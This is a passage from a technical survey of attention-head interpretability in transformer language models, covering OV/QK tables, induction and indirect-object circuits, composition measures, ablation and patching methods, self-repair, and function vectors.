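In a one-layer model without MLP layers, such tables cover nearly everything the heads do, apart from the effects of position and normalisation. The only other contribution to the logits is the product EU, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, for example "Obama" after "Barack". The tables are difficult to use because of their size. Elhage and colleagues note that with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each one has about 2.5 billion entries.

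### Skip-trigrams

Elhage and colleagues searched these tables for large entries in one-layer models. Each finding involves three tokens: an earlier token that the head attends to, the current token, and the next token whose logit the head changes. They call such a triple a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can come between the first and the second. In one, an earlier "Israel" makes "nes" more likely after "K", as in "Knesset".

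Most heads in these models used much of their capacity for copying. They attended only to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, and raised those tokens' logits. Some copying depended on how the tokenizer splits words. The name "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" at the start of a quotation. Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier "Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

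The tables also explain a type of error. A head's OV table doesn't depend on the current token, so a head can't promote different words after different tokens if it attends to the same earlier word from both. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", with a weight of 0.5 each time, and its OV table adds 2 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". It then adds 1 to each logit in both places. This promotes the correct phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also promotes the errors "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" by the same amount.

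Two heads could avoid the error if one attended from "in" and promoted "mind" while the other attended from "at" and promoted "bay". The model can also correct the error elsewhere, for example by making "mind" more likely after "in" generally. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the tables, but did not measure how much they increased the model's loss.

Even in these small models, single entries can be misleading. The softmax compares scores only within a row of the QK table, so a score of 5 in one row may produce less attention than a score of 3 in another. An entry near zero may also mean only that a different head already performs that function.

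### Testing whether a head copies

The OV table has billions of entries, so it has to be summarized. To measure copying, Elhage and colleagues used the table's eigenvalues rather than the more obvious summary, its diagonal, which contains each token's effect on its own logit. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue roughly means that a group of tokens raises the logits of tokens in that same group. The group could be all plural words, or different spellings of one word.

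A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head is unlikely to have mostly positive eigenvalues by chance. Calculating them takes little compute because the nonzero eigenvalues of the OV table are the same as those of W_O U E W_V, which is only 64 by 64 for a head of width 64. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, and inspecting their tables gave the same result.

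The test can be wrong about particular tokens. The toy head passes because its OV table's only nonzero eigenvalue is 3. Yet attending to "cat" doesn't change the logit of "cat", and attending to "sat" raises "mat" more than "sat". Elhage and colleagues point out that a table with only positive eigenvalues can lower some tokens' own logits. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal, so positive eigenvalues show that a head copies on average.

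A stricter test, which requires each token to raise its own logit above all others, could miss heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words. Elhage and colleagues often saw such heads in slightly larger models, where they help with pronouns and verb forms.

### The induction circuit

A one-layer model can copy a token only to places where its training makes that token plausible, while a two-layer model can also use how the current text has continued before. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model without MLP layers does this. L1H8 is one of several induction heads in that model.

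On the text "lamp seven blue of lamp", this head should predict "seven". *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the computation into five steps:

| Step | Head | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous-token head in layer 0 | Attends from "seven" to the "lamp" before it |
| 2 | Previous-token head in layer 0 | Writes information about "lamp" into the residual stream at "seven" |
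| 3 | L1H8 | Computes its query from the second "lamp" and its key at "seven" from what the earlier head wrote there |
| 4 | L1H8 | Attends to "seven", because the query and the key both represent "lamp" |
| 5 | L1H8 | Copies "seven", which raises its logit |

This is a case of key composition. Its contribution to the attention score from position i to position j is a product of weights that one can write out, where e(i) is the embedding of the token at position i:

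```
e(i) × (QK circuit of L1H8) × (OV circuit of the previous-token head)ᵀ × e(j − 1)ᵀ
```

If the product of the two circuits is largest when both tokens are the same, L1H8 will attend to positions whose previous token matches the current one. The formula assumes that the earlier head attends only to the previous token, but in the real model that head also gave some attention to the current token and the one two places back.

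If the account is right, the product in the formula should match tokens with themselves, and the OV circuit of L1H8 should copy. Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue test to both and found strongly positive eigenvalues on each for every induction head in the model. They had first noticed these heads because of their strong key composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, since a large product can just as easily have negative eigenvalues and the selection didn't involve the OV circuits.

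They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads attended as predicted. The induction circuit is one of the better-supported accounts of what particular heads do, because the weights explain how the behaviour seen in this test arises.

### Measuring composition

To find the heads that feed into one another, Elhage and colleagues gave each pair a composition score. With head 1 in an earlier layer than head 2, the three versions are:

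```
through queries:  ‖OV₁ QK₂‖  / (‖OV₁‖ ‖QK₂‖)
through keys:     ‖OV₁ QK₂ᵀ‖ / (‖OV₁‖ ‖QK₂‖)
through values:   ‖OV₁ OV₂‖  / (‖OV₁‖ ‖OV₂‖)
```

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes strongly along directions that the later head reads strongly. Elhage and colleagues subtracted from this score the average score of random matrices of the same shape.

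The original figure of these scores wrongly showed substantial composition only through keys, and only from a single head in the first layer. After publication, the team found a bug in a library they had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. The library reordered the matrices in a product, which leaves eigenvalues unchanged but can change the Frobenius norm. The figure therefore measured how much an induction head's queries use the directions that the previous-token head writes to. This measure is high for induction heads but not for many other kinds of composition.

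The corrected figure still shows key composition with the previous-token head. It also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit in the table above is a minimal version of what the model learned. The bug affected only this figure, not the eigenvalue results or a separate experiment in which removing all value composition changed the model's loss only slightly.

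The score is less useful in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head. They got a clearer signal by splitting heads into singular directions. Starting from one direction in the S-inhibition head L7H9, they recovered much of a known circuit from weights alone. The method did not work for key composition between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, where no single direction stood out. This may be because an induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary, which probably takes many directions.

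### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute some of the noise to how the composition score weights directions. Suppose an earlier head writes along two perpendicular directions, with strength 10 along the first and 1 along the second. If a later head reads the first direction and a third one perpendicular to both, each with strength 1, the composition score is 10 / (√101 × √2) = 0.70. If it reads the second and third instead, the score is 0.07, even though the two heads still share one direction.

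Their measure, the Projection Kernel, ignores strength. It treats the output matrix of the earlier head and the query, key or value matrix of the later head as two 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream. The first principal angle between them is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to 64. The Projection Kernel is the sum of the squared cosines:

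```
PK = cos² θ₁ + cos² θ₂ + … + cos² θ₆₄
```

The score ranges from 0, for orthogonal subspaces, to 64, for identical ones. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score 64²/768 on average, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.11.

The Projection Kernel and the composition score agree on most pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the pairs researchers would investigate, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. In a two-layer model, the Projection Kernel clearly picked out the connections from both of the main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score picked out only one.

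To compare them on GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and checked how early the 36 heads with known roles appeared in the ranking. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking should score roughly 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have known roles.

| Connection | Projection Kernel | Composition score |
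|---|---|---|
| Output to queries | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Output to keys | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Output to values | 0.289 | 0.215 |
| Average | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The composition score is hardly better than chance on average. The Projection Kernel is better but far from perfect, and two general similarity measures score higher than it on values, at 0.409 and 0.428. The Projection Kernel also averaged higher than the composition score in two other small models, with 0.268 against 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and 0.251 against 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

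In a second test, the Projection Kernel was better at ranking pairs of heads with the same role above other pairs, but both measures did poorly. Its area was 0.047 and the other measure's was 0.013, although pairs with the same role are so rare that a random ranking would also score close to zero.

The first test measures whether high-ranking pairs contain heads with known roles, not whether the connections between those heads are real. Some real connections are missing from the top of the ranking. For example, Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token and induction heads affect S-inhibition heads, but their outputs overlap little with the S-inhibition heads' keys. The known roles also come mostly from a single task, so a measure could do badly on this test and still detect connections that matter in other tasks.

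The Projection Kernel can help researchers choose which heads to investigate, but it doesn't identify what a head does. L4H7 stood out because many earlier heads write along directions that its value matrix reads, and many later heads read the directions it writes. This led Yamagiwa and colleagues to test whether it is an identity head.

### Inferring a head's function from its parameters

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced MAPS, a general method based on OV tables. For a relation such as country to capital, they collected token pairs such as "France" and "Paris". For each head, they counted how often the second token ranked near the top of the first token's row in the OV table, usually in the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. They classified a head as implementing the relation if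 this happened for at least 15% of the pairs. They tested 20 relations in six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The same test with the table's signs reversed finds heads that suppress the second token.

To check these scores against real behaviour, they gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores across heads was 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.45 for matching a work to its location and 0.36 for giving a word's last letter.

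They also removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for a relation and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the percentage of questions the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered correctly. The last column covers tasks that use other relations.

| Relation | All heads | Without its heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after removing its heads |
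|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, then 90 |
| Copying names | 100 | 24 | 100 | 90, then 92 |
| Copying | 100 | 68 | 100 | 95, then 88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, then 63 |

For capitals and names, the damage was specific to the relation. The heads for comparatives evidently do other things as well. Because the experiments removed many heads at once, the results support the ranking as a whole but not the label of any one head.

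Testing heads against a list of relations can only find functions already on the list, so the second part of Elhelo and Geva's method doesn't use one. They took the 30 tokens whose embeddings a head's OV circuit lengthens most, listed the five tokens each one promotes, and asked the AI model GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. One head, for example, maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of cases in a human study, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present.

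Coverage of 62% therefore means that 62% of heads had lists with a describable pattern, not that researchers know what those heads do. The result also depends on which part of the table the lists come from. In GPT-2 XL, lists made from the largest entries overlapped by only about 1% on average with the lists that Elhelo and Geva used.

MAPS doesn't use the QK circuit, so it can't show when a head will act. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses the leading singular directions of both the QK and OV circuits to generate descriptions automatically. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) uses only the QK circuit. It calculates the circuit's effective rank, which is 64 if a head of width 64 responds equally to 64 directions and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. In each layer, it classifies the heads with the lowest effective rank as retrieval heads and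 the others as streaming heads, which should need only part of the text. A preset budget fixes the number of retrieval heads, so the method can rank a layer's heads but can't show that the layer has no retrieval heads.

### What the weights leave out

A token table treats the vector at each position as the embedding of the token there, which is accurate only at the start of the model. In later layers, the vector also contains the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers. The table can therefore miss a head's main function, even in the second layer. For example, L1H8 finds its target using another head's output, which L1H8's own QK table doesn't include.

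This affects QK tables most, since both their rows and columns represent input tokens. McCormick's *Inspecting Head Behavior through Pattern Projections* applied a version of these tables to the first four layers of BERT. For L0H2 and the word "drive", the closest matches included "disk", "flash" and "magnetic", which could mean that the head detects the computing sense of the word. For "cat", the same head gave "Bihar" and "hotel", and many of the other lists were just as hard to interpret.

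OV tables are more reliable in later layers, because their columns stand for output tokens and later layers are closer to the output. Elhelo and Geva used their method to describe 60% to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, compared with 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. They suggest that early heads compute general features for later layers to use, which a list of next tokens can't express. Idioms and position are also hard to express as pairs of tokens.

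Normalisation adds a further error because its scaling factor varies with the residual vector, so the size of a table entry isn't the actual change in a score or logit. This matters little within one row of the OV table, since the same factor applies to every entry. But it makes comparisons between paths through different layers unreliable, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

The omission of MLP layers is a larger gap. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and because they are nonlinear, one can't multiply through them as one can through an OV circuit. Composition scores and the Projection Kernel both omit information that reaches a later head through an MLP layer. A behaviour can also be spread over several heads in one layer, so no single head's table shows it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports this even for attention to the previous token.

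Finally, weights don't show which inputs occur. Most pairs of tokens in a table rarely or never appear together, and a head may have a clear OV table for tokens it hardly ever attends to. Yamagiwa and colleagues found many words about politics among those most associated with the output of L10H6 in GPT-2 small, although this head's known role is as a backup name mover. They then averaged the head's effect on next-token probabilities over a large set of web texts, but found no clear function.

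The same uncertainty applies to 25 heads in GPT-2 small that Elhelo and Geva's method added to the known name movers and negative name movers. These heads have OV tables that copy or suppress names, but Wang and colleagues did not find them when studying the John and Mary task. The heads may copy or suppress names in other kinds of text, or they may seldom attend to names at all.

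## Removing and replacing a head's output

A head may be able to copy names even if the model doesn't rely on it to choose a name in a particular sentence. To check, researchers run the model on that sentence and measure the head's output, or change that output and see how the prediction changes. Four common procedures are direct logit attribution, ablation, activation patching and path patching. They can give very different results for the same head because each counts a different part of the head's influence.

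### Four procedures on one pair of sentences

The original sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The changed sentence replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right answer becomes "John". A convenient measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher on average in sentences like these. The difference should therefore be about 3.5 in the original sentence and −3.5 in the changed one. The figures for single heads below are invented.

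Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output adds directly to the logits, by multiplying that output by the unembedding matrix with the final normalisation factor held fixed. If the name mover L9H9 adds 2.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.5 to that of "John", its direct effect on the difference is 2.0. The method takes a single run and changes nothing in the model, but it leaves out the effects of the head's output on later heads and MLP layers. The S-inhibition head L8H6 could score close to zero even if L9H9 depends on its output to attend to the right name.

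Ablation measures how much the model's output changes when a head's contribution is removed, including the head's effects through later layers. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which also removes any constant part that later layers rely on. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference texts. If those texts are similar sentences about other people, L9H9's average output still indicates that a name comes next, but not which name. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on one other text, so L9H9 might now write "Alice". If ablating the head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0, its total effect is 0.5. Its direct effect was 2.0, so later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5.

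Activation patching tests whether a head carries the information that distinguishes an original sentence from a changed version of it. The researcher saves the head's output on the original sentence, runs the model on the changed sentence, and then runs it on the changed sentence again with the saved output inserted. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the original sentence and −3.5 on the changed one, and inserting the saved output raises the second value to −2.1, the head has restored 1.4 of the 7.0 difference, or 20%.

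One can also patch in the other direction, from the changed sentence into the original. The direction matters when heads are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, restoring one repairs the changed run, but damaging one leaves the original run intact.

When Wang and colleagues inserted the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from changed sentences into the originals, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, did the reverse, restoring the same heads' original outputs in changed sentences and recovering 104% of the logit difference.

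Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the effect of one head along a chosen route. For example, to test whether L8H6 matters through the queries of L9H9:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence with the output of L8H6 from the changed one. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, but let the MLP layers and normalisation respond. Record the query that L9H9 computes.
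3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the query of L9H9 with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond.

The fall in the logit difference is the effect of L8H6 through that route. If the route ends at the logits, this is the head's direct effect. The term is broader here than in direct logit attribution, because the effect can still pass through MLP layers. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues took the replacement outputs from sentences with three unrelated names and averaged over more than 200 pairs.

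### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name.

A simple algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that they believe carry out this algorithm. Components that together produce a behaviour are called a circuit.

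| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and record where it is |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went", and record the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and make name movers attend less to "John" |
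| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend from "to" to "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend from "to" to "Mary", and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Using path patching to the logits, they found five heads with large direct effects, the three name movers and the two negative name movers. To check that the name movers copy names in general, they applied these heads' OV circuits to the residual vectors of many names. The input name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

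Patching the name movers' queries then revealed the S-inhibition heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching the induction heads' keys revealed the previous-token heads.

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular position. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name, the position of its first mention, or both. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

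| Repeated name in the other sentence | Same position as in the original | Position of the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone made the model prefer the wrong name, while changing the name alone only halved its preference for the right one. The model's preference for the right name is approximately 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name.

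The position comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. The name "induction head" describes what these heads do on the standard test of repeated random tokens, where they raise the score of the token they attend to. Predicting "went" would not help in this task, and the model uses the induction heads to supply the position instead.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. In each test, they removed heads by mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. F(C) is the average logit difference when only the heads in the circuit C work normally, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model.

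A circuit is faithful if its logit difference is close to the full model's. The circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46, but a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name mover heads, had a gap of only 0.1. So a circuit can closely match the model's performance while leaving out heads that affect the result.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond in the same way to damage. For a set of heads K, the test removes K from both and computes

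```
incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |
```

If the circuit omits a head that can replace one in K, the full model will keep working while the circuit fails. The 26-head circuit did well when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads, and the 13-head circuit did worse. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The 13-head circuit had similarly large gaps. These sets mixed heads from several classes in ways that Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret.

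Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter when some set of other heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The test is fairly weak because the researchers could choose a different set for each head.

The circuit also explains only the attention part of the computation. Every test of the circuit left the MLP layers in place, and the model failed at the task when Wang and colleagues removed every MLP layer after the first.

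One prediction from the circuit did hold up. If the model discards repeated names, repeating both should confuse it. Adding a sentence about Mary between the two clauses made the model wrongly prefer "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

### Backup heads and self-repair

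When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effects of any heads in this task. Other heads wrote the correct name more strongly after the removal. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less, and one of them, L10H7, began to raise it.

The eight backup heads were the ones with the largest effects after the removal, excluding heads that already belonged to another class. Only four closely resemble name movers. Of the other four, two copy both names about equally and two mainly respond to the repeated name.

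Kadem and Zheng point out that common tests of explanations assume that removing one component has the same effect regardless of which other components are present. This assumption is false when other components can compensate, so a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a head was idle.

Compensation also occurs in factual recall, where *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Nobody removes parts of a model in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would produce this robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, as the cause, but they did not test this.

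Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

```
self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If resample ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. "Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair in several families of models, using a million tokens for the smaller ones, and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so removing a head still made predictions worse on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens self-repair exceeded the original effect and the prediction improved.

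Some of this compensation needs no other head or MLP layer. The final normalisation divides the residual vector by a factor that grows with the vector's length, and removing a head often shortens the vector. If S is the factor before the ablation and S′ the factor after it, then for a head whose output only the final normalisation can respond to:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect
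```

For example, if S/S′ is 1.02, the original logit is 15 and the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. They attribute another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of what a head wrote and erase less when the head is missing.

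*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) turns a similar idea into a general explanation. It argues that the compensating parts already work against the head in the intact model, rather than switching on in response to damage, so weakening the head leaves them less to oppose.

To test this on the IOI task, they varied the strength λ of what L9H6 and L9H9 write. At λ = 1 the two heads have their normal activations, at −1 they have those from the same sentence with the names exchanged, and at 0 they are halfway between. For each later head, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the correct answer and fitted a straight line:

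```
contribution = a + γλ
```

A negative γ means that the head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. A head that switched on only after the signal had gone would not follow a straight line. Of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11, seven followed a straight line, all with a negative γ. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, so its contribution rose by nearly 0.9 as λ fell from 1 to 0. The next steepest was L11H2, at −0.127.

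This is good evidence that L10H7 compensates gradually rather than switching on. The explanation is weaker for the backup heads, because L10H1 and L10H6, two of the four that most resemble name movers, hardly responded. However, the experiment changed only two of the three name movers. The extra measurements that Ahmad and colleagues used to check the lines also lay between the fitted points, so they can't rule out a smooth curve.

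### How the method changes the result

Several choices in these experiments can affect which heads look important. Zhang and Nanda varied these choices in activation patching and checked which heads of the IOI circuit they could recover. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

The first choice is how to change the sentence. One method swaps one name for another, as in the example above. Another adds random noise to the name's embedding, which gives the model an input unlike any in its training data. On normal sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a swap. The noise also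 made L0H10 appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps.

The choice of which words to change also affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the three name movers when they swapped the second "John", but almost every method detected all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead. The first change reverses which name is the answer, while the second replaces the names themselves, so the two changes trace different information through the model.

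The third choice is the measure of performance. Measuring probability can miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Swapping the second "John" left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, just short of the 0.027 needed for detection. When three unrelated names replaced all the names in the sentence, the probability fell to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable. Both were detectable with the logit difference, which has no such floor.

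The logit difference also ignores heads that raise every name equally, which would otherwise look as if they helped choose between "Mary" and "John".

The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and preferred to replace the output with an average. Rushing and Nanda compared three kinds of ablation on one head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor decreased on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

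Mean ablation can also produce very different changes in different heads. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, replacing a head's output with its average should put λ near 0. But λ fell outside the normal range of −1 to 1 in 40% of sentence pairs for L9H6, compared with 8% for L9H9.

For activation patching, Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words for similar ones where possible, using the logit difference rather than probability, and trying changes to more than one word. They also advise patching single layers before groups of adjacent layers. In GPT-2 XL, patching several MLP layers together usually gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects, which can make a function look more localised than it is. Because other components can compensate for a removed head (self-repair), it also helps to compare the head's ablation effect with its direct effect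 and to remove likely substitutes together.

### Searching larger models

Removing heads one at a time takes many runs in a large model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. A greedy search tries removing each head separately, leaves out the one whose removal does the most damage, and repeats with the rest. Finding five heads this way takes about 5,120 evaluations of the model.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number to a few hundred by removing many heads at once. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test, and its score falls to 50% without heads A and B or without A and C, but stays at 80% without B and C. The simplest explanation is that A accounts for the whole loss. Compressed sensing applies the same reasoning to hundreds of heads, assuming that only a few matter and that their effects roughly add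 up.

The method removes a different random set of heads in each evaluation, choosing the sets so that every head is absent about equally often. It then estimates an effect x_j for each head j by minimising

```
(1/2m) × Σ_i (score_i − b − Σ_j r_ij x_j)² + c × Σ_j |x_j|
```

Here m is the number of evaluations, b is the score with no heads removed, and r_ij is 1 if evaluation i removes head j and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises nonzero effects, which drives most of them to zero. The task seems to require the heads with the most negative effects.

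The table compares this method with greedy search and with testing each head once. It shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost on each test after zero ablation of the five heads each method found.

| Test | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | Each head once (1,024) | Random sets (100 or 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
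| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

On mathematics and programming, random sets did about as well as testing each head once. They did much better on swearing and worse on rhyming. Greedy search did best throughout, perhaps because it retests the remaining heads after each removal and so can expose those that compensate for the removed heads.

Removing the heads found with random sets lowered average accuracy on four general tests by only 0.4 to 2.8 points, partly because Bair and colleagues had set aside heads that many tasks depend on. Removing just one of those, L1H29, lowered the model's score by 81 points on mathematics and 38 on the general tests. The model then often repeated itself instead of giving wrong answers.

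The method finds the most important heads more reliably than the rest. L16H21 and L15H13 accounted for 35 points of the loss in mathematics. Earlier work on arithmetic in the same model had identified both and found that they tend to attend to the two numbers in a calculation. The results for other heads were less stable. With 100 evaluations, the five heads the method selected included on average a third of the top five found by testing each head once. With 300, they included about half.

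The size of the effect also varied between models and runs. Removing five heads lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's GSM8K score by 60.5 points but Llama 3.2 1B's by only 22.8. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the drop on swearing averaged 32.6 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 30.2.

Bair and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the heads for a task and removing most of the others, and the model did poorly. The five mathematics heads are therefore necessary for much of the model's performance but aren't a complete circuit like the one Wang and colleagues looked for. The study used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from unusual activations rather than missing information.

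### HydraHead

Head-level tests can also guide the design of a model. The computation required by standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates at each token, so it requires much less computation for long texts but is worse at retrieving exact details. Many recent models use standard attention in some layers and a less computationally demanding kind in the rest.

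Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, choose between standard and linear attention separately for each head. In a test of retrieval from long texts, they found that only a few heads in a layer contributed much to the logit of the correct answer, while many others contributed almost nothing. Neighbouring layers, by contrast, had similar outputs, so comparing them gave little guidance on which layers to change. The team therefore kept standard attention only for the heads their tests identified as critical for retrieval, and gave the others linear attention. The selection needs only a few runs on a small set of texts.

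They converted Qwen3-1.7B in this way and trained the result on 15 billion tokens. With seven linear heads for each standard head, it performed about as well overall as a model with three linear layers for each standard layer. Both had the same training setup, so the comparison supports choosing individual heads to make linear, rather than whole layers.

Tan and colleagues also report that their model was more than 69% better than the original Qwen3-1.7B at finding facts in texts of 512,000 tokens. This result is weaker evidence about the choice of heads, because the new model had also received additional training on long texts.

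## Moving a head's output into a different prompt

The patching experiments on John and Mary inserted a head's output into a sentence almost identical to the one it came from. If a head carries a particular computation, such as giving the opposite of a word, its output should also make the model perform that computation in a prompt that doesn't ask for opposites. This is a harder test because the output has to supply the task, rather than restore the model's performance on a task the prompt already sets. Some sets of heads have passed it, but most of the single heads tested so far have not.

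### Function vectors

A model can often work out a task from examples in its prompt. After "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should answer "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads whose output represents the task the model has inferred. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they proceeded as follows:

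1. Run the model on 100 prompts for one task, each with ten correct examples and a new word, and average each head's output at the last token. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and loses most of what is specific to their words.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts for the same task, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →", so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of "dirty" rises.
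4. Repeat this for every head, average the results over 18 tasks, and select the ten heads with the largest effects.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task:

```
effect of head h = P(answer | shuffled prompt, h replaced by its average) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)
function vector  = sum of the average outputs of the selected heads
```

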